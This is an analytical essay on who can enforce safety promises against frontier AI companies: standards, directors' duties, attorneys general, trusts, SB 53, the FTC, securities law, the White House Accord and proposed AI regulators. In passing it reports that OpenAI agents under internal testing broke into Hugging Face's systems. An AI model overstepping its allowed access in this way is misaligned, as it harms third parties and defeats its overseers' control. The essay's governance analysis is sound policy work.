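Suppose an AI company promises that outside experts will test every new model's hacking ability before release, but it skips the test for one model. A criminal then uses that model to shut down a hospital's computers. The table shows who could act, depending on which rule the company or its overseers broke.

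| What someone broke | Who can act | Where | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI Act duty that a standard covers | A national regulator | The regulator, then national courts | An order to fix or withdraw the product, or a fine |
| A standard named in a contract | The customer | The court or arbitrator the contract names | Damages, or an end to the contract |
| Directors' duty to monitor | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Delaware Court of Chancery | Money paid to the company, changes to the board |
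| A public benefit corporation's (PBC's) duty to balance interests | Holders of enough shares | Delaware Court of Chancery | A court order, rarely damages |
| The OpenAI Foundation's charitable duties | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | State courts | Court orders, including the removal of directors |
| The terms of Anthropic's trust | The company and some long-term stockholders | Delaware Court of Chancery | Orders against the trustees |
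| A safety framework published under California law | California's attorney general | State court | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A ban on deceiving consumers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC or a federal court | An order, with penalties for breaking it |
| The duty not to mislead investors in a prospectus | People who bought the shares | Federal or state court | Damages |

The hospital can sue for breach of contract only if it was a customer with a contract that covered the broken promise. It could also sue for negligence, where standards can help its case in a different way.

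### How a voluntary standard gains force

CEN and CENELEC have no inspectors and can't fine a company for ignoring their standards. A standard has legal consequences only when somebody else relies on it.

In Europe, a regulator often enforces the rules. Under the AI Act, a company that sells hiring software has to show that its quality management meets the law. If it has followed EN 18286, the regulator must presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. A company may design its own system instead, but then it has to persuade the regulator that the system is good enough. Makers of some biometric systems can assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they need an outside body to do it.

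A regulator can still overcome the presumption, for example by showing that the company had the right procedures on paper but didn't use them. It can then order the company to fix the product or take it off the market, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules for standalone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The presumption also protects companies from mistakes in the standard, because if a clause is too weak, the regulator has to show that the law requires more.

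Contracts can make a standard enforceable much sooner. If a hospital's contract requires its AI supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, the hospital can sue a supplier that doesn't. Governments can do the same when they buy. American defence contracts commonly require suppliers to follow cybersecurity standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which would otherwise be voluntary. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met such requirements in 15 government contracts. A former employee had brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf, and received $250,000 of the settlement. An AI company's employee could bring a similar case if the company lied to the government about following a safety standard.

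Certification is a third source of pressure. The firm that certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 returns for regular audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The company may then lose customers, especially if their contracts require certification. But the company pays the certifier, and the certifier mostly examines procedures. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that medical device certifiers have no general duty to make surprise inspections, though they must investigate if they have evidence of a problem.

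Courts can also use a standard to judge negligence, which is the failure to take reasonable care. If most AI developers follow a standard on testing for hacking ability, the hospital can cite it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A developer that followed the standard can cite it in its defence. Neither argument is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tugs had no such radio, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

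This might let the hospital claim compensation, but it would have to prove that the missing test would have changed what happened. The company could reply that it would have released the model anyway, or that the criminal would have used a competitor's. The dispute over cracked floors at a Dublin youth centre was simpler, because the builder had bought the defective stone directly from the supplier it sued.

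### Suing directors who failed to watch

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to monitor the company. Delaware lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. It is a derivative suit, which means shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith in both cases, so a director who tried but did the job badly hasn't breached the duty.

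The Boeing case involved both kinds of failure. The board had no safety committee. According to the complaint, the directors also treated the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, mainly as a public relations problem and left the aircraft in service. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later. The court held in September 2021 that the allegations, if true, could amount to bad faith.

Boeing's directors settled two months later for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsman's office where employees could raise concerns. The families of the 346 people killed received none of this money and had to bring their own claims.

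This is quite a good remedy for a company's past mistakes, because it changed who sat on the board and how employees could reach it. It is a weaker deterrent to directors, who paid nothing themselves. It also came just over three years after the first crash.

Most Caremark suits end much earlier. The judge who decided the original case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Before they can question any witnesses, shareholders usually have to explain in detail why the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. The Boeing plaintiffs could do so because they had first obtained many internal records. Delaware has since narrowed shareholders' right to such records, so future plaintiffs may have less evidence.

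Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued its directors after hackers hid malicious code in its software and thousands of customers installed it. They argued that the directors had neglected cybersecurity. The Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022. On the facts alleged, the board had given cybersecurity too little attention, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors acted in bad faith, and the company hadn't broken any law that the directors were supposed to enforce. Directors who approve a lawful but reckless AI release could rely on the same reasoning.

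If OpenAI's directors were accused of having no reporting system, they could also point to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt releases and includes some of the directors. Shareholders suing over the Hugging Face incident would therefore probably have to prove that directors knew about the suspicious activity in June and chose to do nothing, which the public record doesn't establish.

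### Section 367 and the price of a lawsuit

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit against the public's interests only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A Caremark suit doesn't require a holding that large.

Anthropic's listing made this requirement enormously easier to meet. Before the offering, investors valued the company at $965 billion. Two per cent of that was:

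0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion

Now the lower figure applies. At the offer price of $83, the number of shares needed is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100

The minimum value of shares that investors must hold fell by a factor of about 9,650. A hundred investors could meet the requirement together with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000. The statute uses the market value on the day they file, so the number of shares they need depends on that day's price. At $50 a share, they would need 40,000 in total, or 400 each.

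At OpenAI, which is still unlisted, the full 2% would be worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but the foundation can replace the directors, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in selling OpenAI's models. The shareholders who could most easily sue are therefore unlikely to do so for the public's sake.

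In a derivative suit, plaintiffs who clear the threshold must also have owned shares at the time of the decision they object to. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 couldn't bring a derivative suit over the company's decision that February to drop its unilateral pause commitment.

The plaintiffs then have to overcome the legal protection for board decisions that are informed, disinterested and such that a person of sound judgment could approve them. If Anthropic's board read the test results and concluded that a risky release would keep a careful company ahead of careless ones, a judge would probably let the decision stand. The decision would be easier to challenge if the board had released the model without looking at any results.

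The plaintiffs also couldn't easily argue that directors were biased because they owned shares. Under section 365, owning stock in a PBC doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest over the balancing decision. Without a conflict, getting the balance wrong isn't a breach of loyalty or an act of bad faith, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. This matters because a Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. A charter can make the duty stricter, but under section 367 it can't lower the number of shares plaintiffs need to sue.

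In most cases the best realistic result would be an order for the board to reconsider the decision properly. That could still be useful before a release, but it would do little for the hospital, which can't bring this claim unless it also owns enough stock.

Investors who think the directors care too much about safety can bring the same suit, but they would face the same obstacles. The law's deference to directors therefore protects a cautious board as well as a reckless one.

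### The attorneys general and OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's foundation is a charity. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and loosely defined to sue for themselves, so the law lets a state official enforce the charity's duties on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity" and Delaware's attorney general as their representative.

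Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, had a lot of influence over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but kept it after they intervened. Jennings's review lasted more than a year, and she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. The two officials had bargaining power because OpenAI badly needed them not to object, and they won't have that power during routine oversight.

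Their continuing powers are mostly in California's memorandum with the company. The foundation must give the state at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that weakens the foundation's special shares
- the relocation of either organisation's headquarters out of California

The notice doesn't count until it includes all the important facts, and the state can hire experts to review it at the foundation's expense. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to do so every quarter.

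Three weeks' notice gives Bonta time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto. It also doesn't require notice of a model's release or of a decision to skip a test. If OpenAI broke the agreement, either side could take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no penalty, so Bonta would have to ask the judge for a suitable order.

Bonta could also use his general powers over charities, since the memorandum reserves all his rights. A court supervising a charity can order directors to follow the charity's purpose, make them repay misused money or remove them. Bonta might be able to reopen the restructuring if OpenAI had misled him, because his agreement not to object depended on the company's information being accurate. No court has tested how far that condition goes.

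These are the strongest remedies anyone has over the mission of a leading AI company, but they depend on two elected officials with many other duties. The California Attorney General also has reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. The memorandum mentions the company's thousands of jobs and its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to California's economy, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in the state. An official who wins that sort of promise may hesitate before asking a court for something that would drive the company away. Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, filed against both the company and the foundation in November 2026, is good evidence that he will act against OpenAI anyway.

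### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit could have established whether a donor can also enforce OpenAI's mission. Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it towards profit.

Donors normally can't enforce a charity's purpose once they have given the money away. The right to sue belongs to the attorney general or another official unless the trust's terms give it to the donor, according to CALI's textbook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor can't control a nonprofit's decision to convert into a business.

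Musk argued that his donations to OpenAI came with conditions. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that the case depended on whether the donations had created a charitable trust. If they had, she was inclined to stop the restructuring that OpenAI was then planning, but if they hadn't, Musk had no standing.

In January 2026, the judge refused to dismiss Musk's charitable trust claim against OpenAI and let it go to trial, in an order published by FindLaw. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge thought the evidence was unclear. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost his standing by donating through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

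Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that Musk wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from the leadership, and undo the restructuring. Few of the other remedies discussed here would have changed an AI company as much.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and the jury concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021. The verdict form told jurors to stop if they found the claims too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese. They therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

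OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk does own a competing AI company, but the jury didn't rule on his motives. Musk said, more accurately, that the court had not ruled on the merits. He called the deadline a "calendar technicality", but deadlines matter to a charity that has to plan around its structure and to investors who have relied on that structure.

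Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately, but Mondaq reported that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

After the case, only the two attorneys general can clearly enforce the foundation's mission. A donor with well-documented conditions might still succeed if he sued in time. The case did nothing to help people who, like most of the public, have never made a large donation to OpenAI.

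### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no public enforcer of this kind. It is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows even for purposes that aren't charitable, and it depends on the enforcers named in its terms.

Those are Anthropic and some large, long-term stockholders, though Morley and colleagues don't say how much stock they must have held or for how long. The arrangement protects the trust from trustees who steal or use their power for an unrelated cause, but it is badly suited to dealing with trustees who are too lenient. Anthropic's managers are unlikely to sue the trustees for failing to restrain management. A large investor might object if the trustees did too much for safety, but has much less reason to complain if they did too little.

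Delaware's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a person ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an "enforcer" only if that person has an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest". A member of the public therefore could not rely on the interest almost everyone has in AI benefiting humanity. A former trustee or an organisation that works closely with the trust might have a better argument.

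The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 103* (2025), signed that August, expressly allows a purpose trust to give one enforcer or another person the exclusive right to sue. Its sponsors wanted to bring Delaware into line with other places that have modern purpose trust laws. The change gives a trust's designers more certainty about who can sue them, but it could bar people who would otherwise be able to sue.

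The person who creates a trust can also enforce it and can name others to do so, according to Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025). If Anthropic counts as the creator, this adds no new enforcer. But it suggests an easy improvement, because the company could have named an independent safety organisation as an enforcer.

An attorney general has no obvious role either. A trust for the long-term benefit of humanity is arguably charitable in substance, which would bring it under public supervision. But the trustees must help Anthropic combine that mission with the pursuit of profit, and charities don't usually exist to help a company make money. Unless a court found the trust charitable, no public official could make the trustees do their job.

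The trustees have much better remedies when somebody interferes with their own rights. If Anthropic refused to seat a director they had validly elected, they could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide who belonged on the board, in a proceeding designed to be quick. They could presumably also sue if the company withheld information it had agreed to provide.

The trustees can't sue a director for disagreeing with them. They may also be unable to change a decision by replacing directors. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Boston 25 News that they might be unable to remove a majority of the board. One of the trust's four seats depends on a committee that the founders are expected to control.

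### When a published promise becomes law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, makes some of a company's safety promises legally enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The framework must cover certain subjects, including how the developer uses national and international standards and how it deals with risks from its own internal use of models, but the company decides most of what it will do about them.

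California's attorney general can sue the company if it breaks its framework or makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

A $1 million penalty is tiny for the companies covered. OpenAI's revenue passed an annual rate of $40 billion in July 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. A court might count several violations, but even a hundred would cost OpenAI less than a day's revenue. Bad publicity would probably hurt the company more than the penalties.

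SB 53 may have a larger effect through Delaware law. Directors have a lot of freedom to change their minds about a company's promises, but a company that breaks its framework can now be breaking a statute as well as a promise. If directors knew that managers were ignoring the framework and did nothing, their conduct would be closer to that in the Boeing case than to that in the SolarWinds case.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for Californian and EU rules, and found several commitments only in the older one, including stopping further development of a model once it reaches critical capabilities and making an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally,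 while the newer one mostly covers those it releases.

In the hospital example, a developer with OpenAI's two frameworks might avoid SB 53's penalty for skipping the outside test, because only the older framework includes a firm promise of outside testing.

OpenAI is not solely to blame for this. Any company's lawyers will advise it to be careful with promises that carry penalties, and a modest but enforceable promise may be worth more than an ambitious one that the company can drop. But the legislature could have avoided the problem by setting stricter minimum requirements. A company can also revise its framework, but it must publish and explain important changes within 30 days.

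The law's first year has also shown how much its enforcement depends on one official. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The critics could publish the accusation but couldn't sue under SB 53 themselves.

### The FTC and false claims about safety

A company can still face legal action over promises outside the SB 53 framework if they mislead consumers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include advertising a safety test that the company doesn't carry out.

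The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026. In October, CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

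To show deception, the FTC would have to establish that the claim mattered to consumers. That is easy enough for a statement that a chatbot is safe for children, but harder for a commitment about testing unreleased models that appears in a technical policy few subscribers have read.

The FTC often responds to a first offence with an order instead of a fine. The order can last 20 years, and a company that breaks it faces large penalties. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating the order, and to create an independent privacy committee on its board. The FTC could demand something similar from an AI company, such as a safety committee with its own staff. But Facebook agreed to its committee only seven years after the first order, following a second round of alleged violations.

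### Misleading the readers of a prospectus

Anthropic has made many statements about safety and governance in the prospectus for its listing, and investors have unusually strong rights if any of them were false. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the newly registered shares can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company has almost no such defence.

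A single share is enough to bring this claim, and the potential damages are large. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $60 because investors learned that the company had lied about its safety testing, the loss on those shares would be:

980 million × ($83 − $60) ≈ $22.5 billion

That is more than 20,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The company could reduce the amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall, and investors generally recover nothing under the formula while the price stays above $83.

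The statement also has to have been false when the company made it. If Anthropic truthfully described its testing in November 2026 and abandoned that testing in 2027, the prospectus would still have been accurate when it was issued. Courts also tend to assume that no sensible investor relies on vague ambitions. Boston 25 News quotes the filing as saying "We strive to help bring humanity safely" into the age of powerful AI, and it would be very hard to prove that the company hadn't been striving to do that.

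A specific statement about who can remove a director, or which tests the company runs, is much easier to check. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its trust and safeguards accurately, but not to strengthen either. If it misled investors about its testing, they could recover some of their losses, while the hospital would still have to prove negligence.

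## Can the three be combined, and who could then stop a company?

Most penalties for breaking a rule or promise come after the harm is done. Standards bodies, boards and trusts might do more to prevent harm if each supplied what another lacks.

### What each part supplies

Suppose a common standard forbids the release of any model that breaks into computer networks in more than 10% of attempts. An independent auditor tests a new model and finds that it succeeds in 30%. The auditor reports this to a committee of the company's board, which can tell managers to hold the model back. If the committee ignores the report, a trust can replace the directors or a public agency can block the release.

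Without the standard, the auditor could compare the result only with the company's own limit, which might be 40%. Without the auditor, directors would depend on managers for the figure. If no committee had to act on the report, it would go to the managers who want to sell the model. Without a trust or agency above the board, directors who ignored the report would keep their seats.

The body that can stop a company also has to act quickly. A trust that needs weeks to find new directors is mostly useful as a threat, while an agency with the right legal powers could block a release the same day.

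The arrangement can also fail with every part in place, if the company controls them all. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish an evaluator, who can look and warn, from a supervisor, who can also stop an activity. A bank supervisor can question a bank, then warn it, then give it orders, and the bank can't end the supervision by refusing to pay. They would tell the two apart by asking who can dismiss the overseer and who pays. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen signed its accounts until both firms collapsed.

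### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. It is a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
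2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord therefore has a standard, an auditor and a board committee, but no one with authority over the board.

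At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies set deadlines. According to Reuters, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against.

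A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the Accord. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine reports that he told journalists AI firms should police themselves. No federal agency supervises compliance. The Accord doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, require anyone to publish the audit reports, or specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. A company could hire a friendly auditor, release the model despite a bad report, and still claim to have all four layers.

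Trump announced a federal task force on AI five days after the signing, but nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That report would be due around the beginning of February.

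The committee's value depends on who can replace its members. If Anthropic's directors ignored an alarming audit, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could remove at least some of them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for the company, controls the shareholder vote. He could remove committee members who angered him, and nobody else could remove members who ignored the auditor.

State law may strengthen the auditor's position. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. A company would find it harder to pick a friendly auditor if a state decided who qualified.

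### Giving auditors something to check

Auditors also need detailed instructions, which international standards are often too general to provide. An instruction to "assess the risk of misuse", for example, can mean a month of expert testing or an afternoon of paperwork.

The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, is trying to close this gap. OpenAI, one of its founders, says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards and other frameworks into practical assessment criteria. Third parties could then check whether a developer, a data centre or an application meets these criteria.

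For the hacking test, such criteria might specify the version of the model, the tools it can use, the number of attempts and the records the auditor must see. These details can change the result. A model that breaks into 5% of networks with no tools might break into 30% when it can run its own code. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations already asks assessors to disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. If every auditor did this, a 30% result would mean roughly the same thing at different companies.

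Appia has no power to make a company submit to an assessment, and nothing in OpenAI's account makes it responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable. It would provide better assessment methods, which is useful, but the companies that will be assessed are helping to develop them. OpenAI also reports that it takes part in SC 42, the international AI standards committee. That is more involvement than Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described, though membership alone doesn't show how much work OpenAI does there.

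### When rivals agree on a limit

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get something worse. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

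The complaint centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several labs. The plaintiffs object to rivals taking what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

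The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and four executives publicly praising an essay is fairly weak evidence of one. But the suit shows a difficulty for any common standard. Companies that agree only on how to measure hacking ability can still each decide when to release their models. If they also agree not to release any model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts, they restrict what customers can buy. The second agreement protects the public much better but is also more likely to get the companies sued.

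Standards bodies have no general immunity from antitrust law. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, filled a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. They won by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. An AI standard that happened to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could lead to a similar claim.

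Trump's signature on the Accord probably doesn't protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, even though the companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved the scheme. All four defendants in the new lawsuit signed the Accord eleven days after the plaintiffs sued.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worried that they might be protecting their lead over smaller rivals. OpenAI thinks its current talks need no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that two senators have proposed an exemption for sharing information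 about certain dangers, including loss of control and cyber or biological threats. As described, the exemption covers exchanging warnings but might not cover a joint limit on releases.

A third party could reduce the risk. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a government or private governance body should handle safety information that rivals can't safely exchange directly. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private certifiers and let developers choose whether to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, so a certifier could penalise a company by withdrawing its certificate. But a hospital attacked by a criminal using a certified model could be unable to sue the developer for negligence.

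### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would both write rules and run tests. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and it makes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency, the SEC.

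The leading AI companies would fund Hassabis's body. Most of its board members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. They would sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models, and would update the benchmarks as the technology improved.

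Companies would at first submit models to the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not it was open. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, and that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

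In the voluntary stage, the developer of a model that succeeds in 30% of hacking attempts could ignore the result or decline to submit the model. The mandatory stage would give the body the power to stop a release. But the tests come shortly before release, so they would do little about a model that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer were undergoing internal tests.

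People who rarely agree welcomed the proposal. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, has generally opposed technology regulation but preferred this plan to direct government control. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also reports objections. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called the plan a "self-serving roadmap", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

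### FINRA's own record

FINRA's record is discouraging if the aim is to deter large companies. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it.

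FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting reported that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, though SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring or defend securities cases, so it has a stake in the subject, but it used public information that others can check. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found little evidence that FINRA could police brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing.

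These criticisms don't show that investors would be better off without FINRA. It does expel firms, and a broker can't leave it and keep selling shares to the public. Its power comes from public law. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces statutes passed by Congress as well as industry rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) likewise concludes that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

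An AI version would also be weaker because it would depend on a few companies for its budget. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can afford to lose one. If six AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply about 17% of the budget, and if only three paid, each would supply about 33%. Before failing a major model, the body's managers would have to wonder whether the model's developer would keep paying.

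Independent board members would help only partly. FINRA's public governors already outnumber those from industry, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note concerns in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such members can develop conflicts of their own. The paper proposes keeping AI companies' money away from the people who define "safe" and spending it instead on shared testing equipment, with public-interest institutions running the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

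### An agency that can block a release

Amodei wants the government to have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, because from the start a federal agency could block a model's release. The plan avoids Hassabis's voluntary stage, when the most reckless company has the least reason to take part. It also requires Congress to pass a law and the agency to hire people who can judge the tests.

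Anthropic's lobbying has been less bold than Amodei's public proposal. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that the company shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and let companies pay their own evaluators. Its conditions for blocking a dangerous model were so strict that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

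The government has already shown that it can stop a company without a new agency. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". The order worked quickly, but there was no published test that Anthropic could use to learn what it had to fix, or that outsiders could use to judge whether the department had been right.

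Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, rejects both self-regulation and an antitrust exemption. In *Slippery slop*, she argues that liability and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, and asks Congress to consider compulsory testing and independent supervision. Both would protect the public better than a voluntary body could, though Khan also thinks that money in politics makes it hard for Congress to pass even popular measures.

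Others want to change who writes the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that civil society groups and governments take part, and that the standards cover companies' conduct towards competitors and users as well as technical questions. It points to international bank capital standards, which national regulators enforce. (Google and Meta donate to Brookings.) Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments from the start, and protect funding for research on how privacy and other rights are affected.

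A seat would let these groups see problems early and object, as consumer and labour groups already do on Europe's AI standards committee. They could stop a release only if the body had that power and its voting rules gave them enough weight.

### From a public regulator to a private authority

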